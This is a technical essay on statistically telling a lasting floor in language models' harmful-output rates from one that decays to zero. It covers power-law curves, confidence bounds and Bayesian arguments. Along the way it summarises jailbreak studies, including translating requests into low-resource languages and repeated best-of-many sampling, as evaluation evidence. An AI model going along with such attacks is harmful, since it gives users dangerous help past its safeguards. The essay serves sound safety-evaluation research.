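# Telling a lasting floor in harmful outputs from a rate that slowly falls to zero

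## The question and the terms needed to state it

A language model answers a query by drawing each word from probabilities that it computes, so the same query can get a refusal one time and usable instructions for a crime the next. Developers use computing power to make harmful outputs rarer. They train the model on examples of safe behaviour, attack it and train it on the attacks that worked, or let it reason for longer before it answers. Using more computing power usually lowers the rate of harmful outputs, but it is much less clear where the rate ends up. It might keep falling toward zero as computing power grows, or it might level off at a small value that more computing power, used in the same way, would not reduce. The two cases can look nearly identical at every amount of computing power that anyone has tried.

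Even low rates of harmful output matter because people use these models so much. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. A year later, OpenAI counted over a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate that a smaller service, with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm from each, would produce one harmful output a day on average. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that safety training pushes undesirable outputs into the tail of the distribution, where testers almost never see them but a large enough public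 still does.

### What fixes a harm rate

Mitigation compute, C, is the compute a developer uses to reduce harmful outputs. The harm rate, p(C), is the probability that an output is harmful after the developer has used C. This probability is defined only once we specify which queries the model gets, how it samples its answers, who decides what counts as harmful, and what kind of mitigation the compute is used for.

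The query risk of a query is the probability that the model, sampled once on that query, produces an output that a judge (a person or another model) labels harmful. Angell and colleagues use this definition; Jones, Tong and colleagues call the same quantity the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). The harm rate is the average query risk over a stated distribution of queries.

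The choice of distribution can change that average greatly. A list of blunt requests for bomb-making instructions and a random sample of a day's traffic will give very different harm rates for the same model. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a query, with no attempt to trick the model, can change its query risk by several orders of magnitude. Test sets also contain queries that don't belong there. Of the ten "harmful" political prompts in one published collection, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one, with seven borderline and two fine.

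How answers are sampled matters just as much. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The harm rate under random sampling is a third quantity, the share of all those random answers that were harmful. A "best of many" figure can be high while the harm rate is tiny, because K independent attempts at a query with risk q produce at least one harmful output with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% risk, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Some papers mix these quantities up. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which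 one attack scored 31% on a single answer per prompt and its rival scored 89% on the best of 392 answers.

The judge can change the result more than either. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while a language model following written scoring instructions counted 2.7%. For one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but gives no help with the request. Even with a fixed judge, researchers must choose a threshold. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would define a different p(C).

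Studies differ in how they use and measure compute. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, use it for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it, and report the amount as a fraction of the compute used in the model's original training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, do no adversarial training and instead let the model reason for longer when answering. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) measures reasoning in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and makes the model answer once it reaches a token limit. A tenfold increase in compute therefore means something different in each experiment, and a floor under one kind of mitigation needn't be a floor under another. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment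 Scaling Laws*, similarly argues that each fitted exponent describes a particular combination of risk, method and evaluation, and that a better method can change it.

### Two hypotheses about the limit

A harm rate p(C) has a floor if it approaches a positive constant as C, the mitigation compute of a given kind, grows without limit. It decays to zero if, for any positive number, however small, there is a compute budget beyond which p(C) stays below that number. Both definitions concern the limit, so neither rules out temporary increases. Zaremba and colleagues saw attack success rise at first in some settings, apparently because a model with very little time to reason couldn't follow the attacker's instructions.

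Their experiments also give reason to take both hypotheses seriously. On many tasks with clear rules, such as arithmetic with a planted instruction to give a wrong answer, the attack success rate fell toward zero as reasoning time grew. On requests for misuse, where even people disagreed about what counted as a violation, an adaptive attacker kept succeeding at every level of compute tested. The measured zeros are encouraging, but no finite run of harmless outputs can establish that the rate is exactly zero.

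A harm rate that decays to zero may fall too slowly to be reassuring. Suppose the rate were 0.1 divided by (1 + log₁₀ C), with C = 1 as the smallest compute budget. This curve approaches zero, but it is still at 1.4% after a millionfold increase in compute and reaches 0.2% only at C = 10^49, which is more compute than anyone will ever use. A developer would much rather have a floor at 0.2%. In practice, the hypotheses matter because of what they imply at budgets someone might reach, and working that out requires a particular form for the curve.

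### Power laws, and a pair of curves

The usual form is a power law, p(C) = A·C^−α, with A and α positive. A is the harm rate at C = 1, and the exponent α sets how fast the rate falls. If α = 0.5, multiplying the budget by 100 divides the harm rate by 10, whether the budget goes from 1 to 100 or from 10,000 to a million. A power law decays to zero, so some finite budget brings the harm rate down to any target above zero, but that budget can be huge. With A = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a harm rate of one in a million takes C = 10^10.

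A log-log plot makes power laws easy to recognise. On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal additions, and on a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at even intervals. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

log p = log A − α·log C,

which is a straight line with slope −α. A curve with a floor can't stay straight on such a plot. It bends and flattens toward a horizontal line at the height of the floor. Zero has no place on the plot at all, because its logarithm doesn't exist.

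Researchers have reasons to try this form first. A language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, and Canale notes that some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. The form also has a plausible mechanism. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) associates exponential decline with a learner that removes a fixed share of its uncertainty at each trial, and power-law decline with one that works through a long tail of increasingly rare situations. If harmful outputs come from many unusual queries that training reaches one after another, safety training looks more like the power-law case. But this is an analogy, and it doesn't establish whether training will reach all of those queries.

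Now take two harm rates, again with C = 1 as the smallest budget. One is a pure power law, 0.1·C^−0.5. The other, 0.002 + 0.098·C^−0.544, has a floor at 0.2%.

| Mitigation compute C | Power law, 0.1·C^−0.5 | With a floor, 0.002 + 0.098·C^−0.544 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.16% | 3.00% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.21% |

Suppose a developer has tested budgets up to C = 100. The curves agree at C = 1 and C = 100, and in the middle of that range they differ by 0.16 percentage points, a gap that only a large sample could reveal. The curve with the floor is lower between those two budgets, so a developer choosing a method on these results would, if anything, choose the one that is about to level off.

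On a log-log plot, the power law has a constant slope of −0.5. The curve with the floor starts with a slope of about −0.53 and flattens only to −0.44 by C = 100. Noisy measurements could easily hide a change that small. The flattening becomes obvious at larger C, with a slope of about −0.13 at C = 10,000 and −0.01 at C = 1,000,000, where more compute barely lowers the rate.

With a billion queries a day, both curves give ten million harmful outputs a day at C = 100. At C = 1,000,000, the power law gives 100,000 a day and the curve with the floor gives about 2.05 million, about twenty times as many. Another hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the power law's figure to 10,000 a day, but no increase would bring the curve with the floor below two million. This arithmetic treats p(C) as the harm rate over the day's actual queries. If the rate were measured on a list of deliberately harmful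 requests, calculating the daily total would also require the share of traffic that such requests make up and the harm rate on all other queries.

If the rate follows the power law, a developer might reasonably keep adding more of the same mitigation, but if it has a floor, the developer should stop and look for a different kind, or for a safeguard outside the model.

### Estimating a rate and extrapolating a curve

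Telling these cases apart takes two inferences. One is estimation, which means using a finite number of outputs to work out the harm rate at a budget the developer has tested. At C = 100 this is easy, since 10,000 outputs would contain about a hundred harmful ones. At C = 1,000,000 the same sample would contain about one if the power law were true. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, where sampling the model and counting takes too much compute to be feasible. Dorman and colleagues observe that the count for a rare enough event will almost certainly be zero, and they treat estimating its probability as a separate problem, using methods from statistical physics. Larger samples and better sampling methods both help with estimation.

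The other inference is extrapolation from the estimated rates at tested budgets to the rate at an untested budget. Even if a developer knew the harm rate exactly at C = 1, 10 and 100, infinitely many smooth curves would pass through those three points, some falling to zero and others to floors anywhere below 1%. Choosing among them requires a shape assumption, which is an assumption about how the harm rate behaves beyond the largest budget tested. One such assumption is that the harm rate follows a power law. Another is that it follows a power law plus a constant, which is more cautious because it allows for a floor if the data support one.

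*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits a curve of the more cautious kind, which allows for a floor. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and the study measures the probe's error rather than a harm rate. On the Qwen2.5 family of models, the fitted floor was zero on five of six tasks and never exceeded 0.002, for models between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and up to a million training labels. That is good evidence that the error hadn't visibly levelled off within that range. But a floor of 0.002 is also what produces two million harmful outputs a day in the worked pair above, so whether a fitted floor of zero is reassuring depends on how small a floor the experiment could have detected.

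### Curves in queries, attempts and attacker compute

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* warns that calling a curve exponential or a power law is meaningless unless you name the variable on the horizontal axis. This matters here because many of the best-known scaling curves in this literature plot something other than mitigation compute on that axis.

Jones and colleagues hold the model fixed and vary the number of queries. They use measurements on, say, 900 queries to forecast the highest query risk among 90,000. In the misuse cases, 86% of their forecasts for that increase were within a factor of ten. These forecasts are useful for a deployment, but sending a model more queries doesn't change p(C). It increases the number of harmful outputs and the highest risk of any query sent.

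Trends plotted against the number of attempts per prompt are even easier to misread. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studies experiments in which an attacker tries the same harmful prompt k times and succeeds if any attempt works. The plots show a straight line falling toward zero on log-log axes, but the line tracks the negative logarithm of the average success rate, so at zero the attacker succeeds every time. For each prompt, this quantity falls exponentially with k. The power law appears only in the average across prompts, because a few prompts have extremely low success rates and take many attempts to work.

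Other work varies the attacker's resources. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots risk against the attacker's compute, and Zaremba and colleagues use attacker resources and the model's reasoning time as separate axes. Howe and colleagues plot the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling both leaves the success rate unchanged. They found slopes below 1 at every model size they studied, so attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute. A harm rate under attack therefore depends on both sides' resources, and it can be written as p(C) only if the attacker's resources stay fixed. If they grow along with C, the measured rate may level off even though the mitigation would have driven it to zero against a fixed attack.

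Canale fixes a target and asks how the mitigation compute needed to reach it changes as models get larger. Reanalysing public data on adversarially trained classifiers, he finds that the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grows roughly as model size to the power 0.60. That exponent relates compute to model size, so it can't be used as α. The budget he measures is the value of C at which p(C) crosses the target, and no such value exists for a target below the floor. The power law and the curve with the floor reach a 10% target at the same budget. The power law reaches a 0.1% target at C = 10,000, but the curve with the floor never reaches it.

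## Bounding a harm rate from few or no observed failures

Suppose a developer applies a given amount of mitigation compute to a model, then samples n outputs and finds that k are harmful. If each output answers a query drawn independently from the stated distribution, each has the same probability p of being harmful, regardless of the others. The count k then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The natural estimate of p is k/n, but it is much harder to tell how far the true rate could be from that estimate, especially when k is zero.

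### The rule of three

A model with harm rate p gets through n independent draws without a harmful output with probability (1 − p)^n. To turn a clean test into a 95% upper confidence bound, find the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

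p ≈ 3/n.

When a test of n outputs finds no harmful ones, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the harm rate. If the true rate were higher, the test would have found at least one harmful output more than 95% of the time. The 95% means that bounds calculated this way would exceed the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. It isn't the probability that this particular model's rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on how plausible the different rates were beforehand.

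AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that zero harmful outputs in 520 gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A bound of one in a million requires about three million harmless outputs, and a judge has to read all of them.

The 3 in the rule comes from putting the whole 5% allowed error on one side. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which allows an error of α/2 on each side. After a clean test, its upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n for a 95% interval (α = 0.05). A bound of one in a million then takes about 3.7 million clean outputs. So two evaluators can both report "95%" after the same clean test and give bounds that differ by almost a quarter. Both formulas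 assume that the tester fixed n in advance. A tester who uses the results to decide when to stop needs sequential methods instead.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. The same can happen in small safety tests. Thirty clean outputs give an upper bound of about 10% on the harm rate, but the bound is that high because the test was small, so it's no reason to think the model is dangerous.

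### Intervals when some outputs are harmful

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any count. Let X be the number of harmful outputs in n independent draws. The upper limit p_U and the lower limit p_L solve

P(X ≤ k) = 0.025 when the rate is p_U,

P(X ≥ k) = 0.025 when the rate is p_L,

where P(X = i) = [n!/(i!(n − i)!)]·p^i·(1 − p)^(n − i). A rate above p_U would rarely produce so few harmful outputs, and a rate below p_L would rarely produce so many. Nobody has to solve these equations by hand. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the answer in terms of the beta distribution, which standard software can compute: p_U is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), and p_L is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1).

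Even with 10 harmful outputs in 10,000, the 95% interval for the harm rate runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018, a difference of almost a factor of four. Angell and colleagues use this case in a footnote to show how noisy their reference estimates are. The footnote misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10^−4, which is below the lower end; it should be 1.8 × 10^−3.

Many evaluations instead use a normal approximation for the estimate p̂ = k/n and report p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With 10,000 outputs, the two methods compare as follows.

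| Harmful outputs in 10,000 | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.037% |
| 1 | −0.010% to 0.030% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 0.038% to 0.162% | 0.048% to 0.184% |
| 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With a hundred harmful outputs, the choice of interval method makes little difference. With one, the normal approximation gives an interval that includes negative probabilities and whose upper end is about half what it should be. With none, it gives an interval of zero width at zero, wrongly implying that the model never produces harm.

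Bowyer and colleagues tested the shortcut on simulated evaluations, drawing the true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Most of those rates were far from zero, and the shortcut does much worse near zero. If the true harm rate is one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 outputs finds no harmful ones 37% of the time. The interval then collapses to zero and misses the true rate. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time in this case.

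Some statisticians prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is approximate, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The choice makes little difference to an upper bound on a rare harm. For 10 harmful outputs in 10,000, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.00054 to 0.00184, and its upper end is practically the same as Clopper-Pearson's. Of these methods, only Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage.

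An interval like this can rule out some floors. In the earlier pair of curves, the power law gives a harm rate of 0.10% at C = 10,000 and the curve with the floor gives 0.27%. If a developer found 10 harmful outputs in 10,000 at that budget, the upper limit of 0.18% would exclude the curve with the floor, but not one that levels off at 0.1%.

Anyone arguing that a floor exists needs a lower limit above zero, but a test with no observed failures leaves the lower limit at zero however large n is. For a single prompt, Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound from the model's token probabilities. Their algorithm searches for harmful continuations and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones it finds, where each output's probability is the product of its successive token probabilities. If the judge's labels are right, the total is certain not to exceed the true probability of harm, because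 it leaves out only the harmful outputs that the search missed. But the bound may be far below the true value, and a positive bound at one budget doesn't show that the rate would stay positive as C grows.

### Many outputs from few queries

So far every output has answered a fresh query, but evaluators often sample each of a few hundred queries many times. Taking 1,000 outputs from each of 300 queries gives 300,000 outputs, but they aren't independent samples of the query distribution. A risky query contributes many harmful outputs, and if a dangerous kind of query isn't among the 300, resampling won't reveal it. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling all the answers into a single standard error, and separates the variance due to the choice of queries from the variance due to sampling answers.

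For harm rates the split looks like this. Let m be the number of queries, K the number of outputs from each, and V the variance of query risk across the distribution. The variance of the estimated harm rate p̂ is

Var(p̂) = V/m + (p(1 − p) − V)/(mK).

Only more queries can reduce V/m. Writing ρ for V/(p(1 − p)), which measures how strongly outputs to the same query resemble each other, gives the same variance as

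Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/(mK)]·[1 + (K − 1)ρ].

The left bracket is the variance for mK independent outputs, and the right bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance.

Suppose that 1% of queries have a query risk of 10% and the rest have none. The harm rate is 0.1%, V is 0.000099 and ρ is about 0.099. With K = 1,000 the design effect is 100, so the 300,000 outputs estimate the harm rate about as precisely as 3,000 independent ones would. The standard error is 0.058 percentage points. A calculation that ignored the clustering would give 0.0058. Generating ten times as many outputs per query, 1,000 instead of 100, cuts the variance by less than 8%. Spreading the same 300,000 outputs over 300,000 queries would divide the variance by 100.

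This does the most damage when a test finds no harmful outputs. In the example, the chance that none of the 300 queries is a risky one is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. All 300,000 outputs would then be harmless, and an evaluator who applied the rule of three to them would report a bound of one in 100,000, a hundredth of the true rate. Without any assumption about how risk is spread across queries, 300 clean queries support a bound of 3/300, or 1%. One output per query would have given the same bound, because the data can't rule out that almost 1% of queries always get a harmful output and the test happened to include none of them.

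The smaller bound is valid for a different quantity, the average risk on those 300 queries. If the stated query distribution consists of only those queries, each equally likely, then choosing them adds no sampling error, and 300,000 clean outputs bound the average risk at one in 100,000. An evaluator should say which of the two harm rates the bound applies to.

Correcting for clustering is hard because ρ can't be estimated from a test with no harmful outputs. Kaur also advises against dividing n by the design effect and putting the result into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the formula needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a model in which risk varies from query to query. Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from simulations of clustered questions, in which only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage across sample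 sizes.

Queries can also be related, as when a test set contains many variants of one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates from the test raised this only to 85%, because ten templates give limited information about how much templates differ. Intervals widened with a value of ρ from separate pilot data contained the true score close to 95% of the time. The study measured accuracy, but a list of harmful requests built from a handful of templates has the same problem.

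Attacks by human testers are an extreme case. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred.

Published safety results don't always give enough information to calculate the harm rate per response, which is closer to what users experience than the rate per prompt. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses.

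### What one output per query misses

Sampling each query many times is still useful for finding out how risk is spread across queries. Angell and colleagues did this in the experiment mentioned earlier, which tested Llama-3.1-8B and four other small open models, all safety-trained. The 313 harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and contained no jailbreaks. The table compares one greedy output per request (always choosing the most likely next token) with 10,000 random outputs at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered.

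| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% is a single request out of 313. Llama-3.1-8B at first looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B because it had harmful outputs on fewer requests, but after 1,000 samples per request it had them on more.

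The right-hand column is easy to over-read. A request counts if just one of its 10,000 outputs is harmful, so 74.0% is compatible with an average harm rate on these requests as low as 0.0074%. The column is also very sensitive to errors by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless outputs would count 63% of safe requests as having a harmful output. The two columns also differ in sampling method as well as number of samples. Still, for all five models, the share of requests with a harmful output rose steadily as the number of random samples grew, as expected if many requests have a small but positive query risk.

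For a fixed number of outputs, sampling one random output from each of many queries still gives the most precise estimate of the harm rate. Using one output per query causes problems when the output is greedy, or when evaluators use it to classify the query as safe or unsafe. A greedy output measures a different quantity, and Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In his example, a model that averages 2/3 on a true/false test at temperature 1 averages 3/4 at temperature 0.

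Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 876 harmful prompts 20 times each from four small models, at several temperatures, and had a judge label each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, and Larsen recommends up to ten samples per prompt for a reliable label. This is sensible for finding a model's usual behaviour but of little use for estimating rare harm. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in a thousand tries will nearly always have "refusal" as its majority label, and even 20 refusals out of 20 only put an upper bound of about 14% on the query risk.

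An evaluation with one greedy output per query could therefore badly mislead someone plotting harm against mitigation compute. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B had only five requests left to fix. A little more safety training might bring the measured rate to zero while most of the 313 requests kept a positive query risk. Repeated sampling avoids this, but it took more than three million outputs per model here. Even 1,000 ordinary samples per request missed many of the risky requests that Angell and colleagues found with 500 importance samples. Importance sampling draws outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference.

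## What clean tests can and cannot show about a rate of zero

The bounds above apply only to budgets the developer has tested. A floor also concerns budgets nobody has tried, so a test can tell the developer about it only with some assumption about how the harm rates at different budgets are related. The mildest useful assumption is that more mitigation compute never raises the harm rate. Some experiments have found exceptions, but where the assumption holds, an upper bound on the rate at a tested budget is also an upper bound on the floor.

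### Bounding the floor from above

The floor f is the limit that the harm rate p(C) approaches as the budget C grows, and it is zero if the rate decays to zero. If p(C) never rises as C grows, then p(C) ≥ f at every budget, so an upper confidence bound on p(C) at any tested budget is also an upper confidence bound on f. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean, independent outputs show with 95% confidence that the floor is at most about one in 10,000, whatever formula the curve follows.

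A developer can pool clean tests run at different budgets. Suppose the tests draw N independent outputs across all budgets. If the floor is f, each output has a probability of at least f of being harmful, so the chance that all N are harmless is at most (1 − f)^N. The rule of three follows from this inequality and gives an upper bound of 3/N on the floor. Ten clean tests of 3,000 outputs therefore bound the floor as tightly as one clean test of 30,000. The developer has to choose which tests to pool before seeing the results, because leaving out tests that had harmful outputs would make the bound invalid.

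### Why no test can settle the question alone

An upper bound of 3/N is compatible with any floor below 3/N. No analysis of clean tests, however clever, can establish that there is no floor at all, as the following argument shows.

Suppose a developer labels N outputs, at any budgets, and applies a rule that sometimes leads to the conclusion "this rate decays to zero". Let p(C) be a curve that does decay to zero, and let β be the probability that the developer correctly concludes this when p(C) is the true curve. Now consider a second curve that equals p(C) wherever p(C) is above a tiny floor f, and equals f everywhere else. If labels for both curves are generated from the same random numbers, the two labels for any one output differ with probability at most f, so all N pairs agree with probability at least 1 − Nf. When the second curve is the true one, the developer therefore wrongly concludes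 "decays to zero" with probability at least β − Nf.

With three million outputs and a floor of one in a billion, Nf is only 0.003. As f shrinks, the chance of wrongly concluding that the rate falls to zero approaches β, the chance of concluding this when it is true. So if a developer limits the chance of a false conclusion to 5% for every possible floor, the chance of a correct one is also at most 5%. The developer could do as well by ignoring the data and declaring a rate of zero at random 5% of the time. Testing more outputs can rule out smaller floors, but no finite number of outputs can rule out every floor above zero.

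Proving that a floor exists is harder still. Let p(C) be a curve with a positive floor, and let M be the largest budget tested. A second curve that equals p(C) up to M and p(M)·M/C beyond it never rises and decays to zero, but it gives the same rate as p(C) at every tested budget. The labels have the same distribution under both curves, so any rule for detecting a floor gives a positive result equally often under both. Testing more outputs at these budgets wouldn't help, since even exact rates up to M would show only that the floor lies between zero and p(M).

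For planning, a developer may not need to know the limit. Suppose the harm rate is 1% at C = 100, and there are grounds for believing that it never falls faster than in inverse proportion to compute. At C = 10,000 it must then be between 0.01% and 1%. That range is wide, but it requires only an assumption about how steeply the rate falls. The lower end keeps falling as C grows, so this assumption can't establish a floor.

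### The same obstacle in statistics

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the classic result of this kind in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. If a distribution could be almost anything with a finite mean, no test of whether its mean is zero can detect a non-zero mean more often than it gives false alarms. The proof mixes in values so extreme that they can move the mean anywhere, with a probability so small that a sample of fixed size will almost never contain one.

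Harm labels avoid the worst of this because they are always 0 or 1. If a test misses a fraction f of cases, those cases can change the average by at most f. The rule of three can therefore bound a harm rate, but no comparable bound exists for the mean of a quantity that can be arbitrarily large.

Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, connect this theorem to a more general one that Kraft published in 1955. A test can guarantee more correct detections than false alarms only if the two hypotheses stay some minimum distance apart, even when each includes mixtures of its possibilities. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. In the argument about tiny floors, the distance is at most Nf, which can be arbitrarily small, and in the argument about a later decline, it is exactly zero. Bertanha and Moreira's remedy is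 to restrict the hypotheses. In one of their examples, economists look for a jump in an average at a cutoff, such as a test score that decides who attends summer school. No valid test has any power unless the economists limit how steeply the average can vary near the cutoff. A shape assumption restricts the hypotheses about the harm rate in the same way.

Bounds in one direction can hold without such restrictions. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, gives the example of counting the peaks of an unknown distribution. Data can support the claim that it has at least three peaks, but never that it has at most three, because it could always have another peak too small to notice. Donoho's method searches all the distributions compatible with the sample and reports the smallest number of peaks among them. For a harm rate the direction is reversed, because a decline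 after the data end can only lower the floor. Searching all the non-increasing curves compatible with the data gives a largest possible floor, and the smallest possible floor is always zero.

### Giving zero some prior weight

A confidence bound doesn't attach a probability to zero. Bayesian inference can, provided the evaluator gives zero some weight to begin with. Let θ be the prior probability that the harm rate at the tested budget is exactly zero, and put the remaining 1 − θ on a single alternative rate q. A model with a rate of zero always passes a test of n outputs, and a model with rate q passes with probability (1 − q)^n. Bayes' theorem then gives

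P(zero, after n clean outputs) = θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n].

With θ = 1/2 and n = 30,000, the result depends almost entirely on q.

| Alternative rate q | Chance of a clean test at rate q | Posterior probability of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 0.050 | 0.953 |
| 10^−5 | 0.741 | 0.574 |
| 10^−6 | 0.970 | 0.507 |
| 10^−7 | 0.997 | 0.501 |

The test is good evidence that the rate is zero rather than one in 10,000, but almost no evidence that it is zero rather than one in ten million. Reaching a 0.95 probability of zero against the smaller rate would take about 29 million clean outputs.

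A real evaluator would spread the other half of the prior over many rates, and how they spread it matters just as much. Spreading it evenly between 0 and 1 gives zero a posterior probability of 0.99997, because nearly all the weight falls on rates high enough that 30,000 outputs would almost certainly include a harmful one. With the same data and the same prior weight on zero, the posterior probability is 0.65 if the evaluator instead gives equal weight to each factor of ten between 10^−9 and 10^−1.

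The hypothesis that the rate is exactly zero is also doubtful, because a language model normally gives every possible next token some positive probability. Under unrestricted random sampling, any harmful text that fits within the length limit therefore has a positive probability, however small. Numerical rounding or a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens could make this probability exactly zero, but safety training alone generally won't. It makes more sense to put prior weight on a rate that decays to zero, which allows p(C) to be positive at every budget.

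The calculation then has to use the rate that each curve predicts at the tested budget. In the worked pair, the power law and the curve with a 0.2% floor both predict a 1% harm rate at C = 100, so no result at that budget can change the odds between them. At C = 10,000, a test of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of being clean under the power law and a 7% chance under the curve with the floor. A clean result would therefore move even odds to about five to one in favour of the power law. But it would count only against that particular floor, because a curve that had already levelled off at 0.1% would give a clean test the same 37% chance.

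### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have faced this problem for decades, and some have tried to make their conclusions depend less on the prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs, and reports the worst posterior result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early formal treatment.

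*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) calls software perfect if its failure rate is zero, meaning that it will never fail in a specified operating environment, however long it runs. Requirements such as a failure probability below 10^−9 per hour for flight-critical systems motivated the work, because demonstrating them would take an infeasible amount of testing. A claim of perfection is also useful because a 99% probability of perfection gives 99% confidence that the system will survive any number of uses. With a nonzero failure rate, a system that must survive ten times as many uses needs a rate ten times lower for the same confidence.

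Their assessor states two beliefs. One is θ, the probability that the failure rate is zero, and the other is x, the probability that it is at least some value y. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining weight, 1 − θ − x, just above zero, where a clean test hardly counts against it. After n clean tests, the posterior probability of perfection is then

θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)^n],

which can never exceed θ/(1 − x). With θ = 0.5 and x = 0.1, unlimited clean testing raises the probability from 0.50 to only 0.56. Zhao and colleagues consider results like this too conservative to be of much practical use. They propose that the assessor look through the allowed priors before testing and strike out the unbelievable ones. That works if the assessor has good reason to disbelieve in tiny failure rates. For someone trying to rule out a small floor, though, those are exactly the rates in question.

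Clean tests can more easily support a weaker claim than a rate of zero, such as that a system will probably get through its next period of use without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, derive a lower bound on the probability of this. If the failure rate is very low, the next period will probably go well, and if the rate is high, past use would probably have revealed it, so the worst case is somewhere in between. If the prior probability that the software has no faults is 0.5, then after one year without failures, the probability of another such year at the same level of use is at least 0.83.

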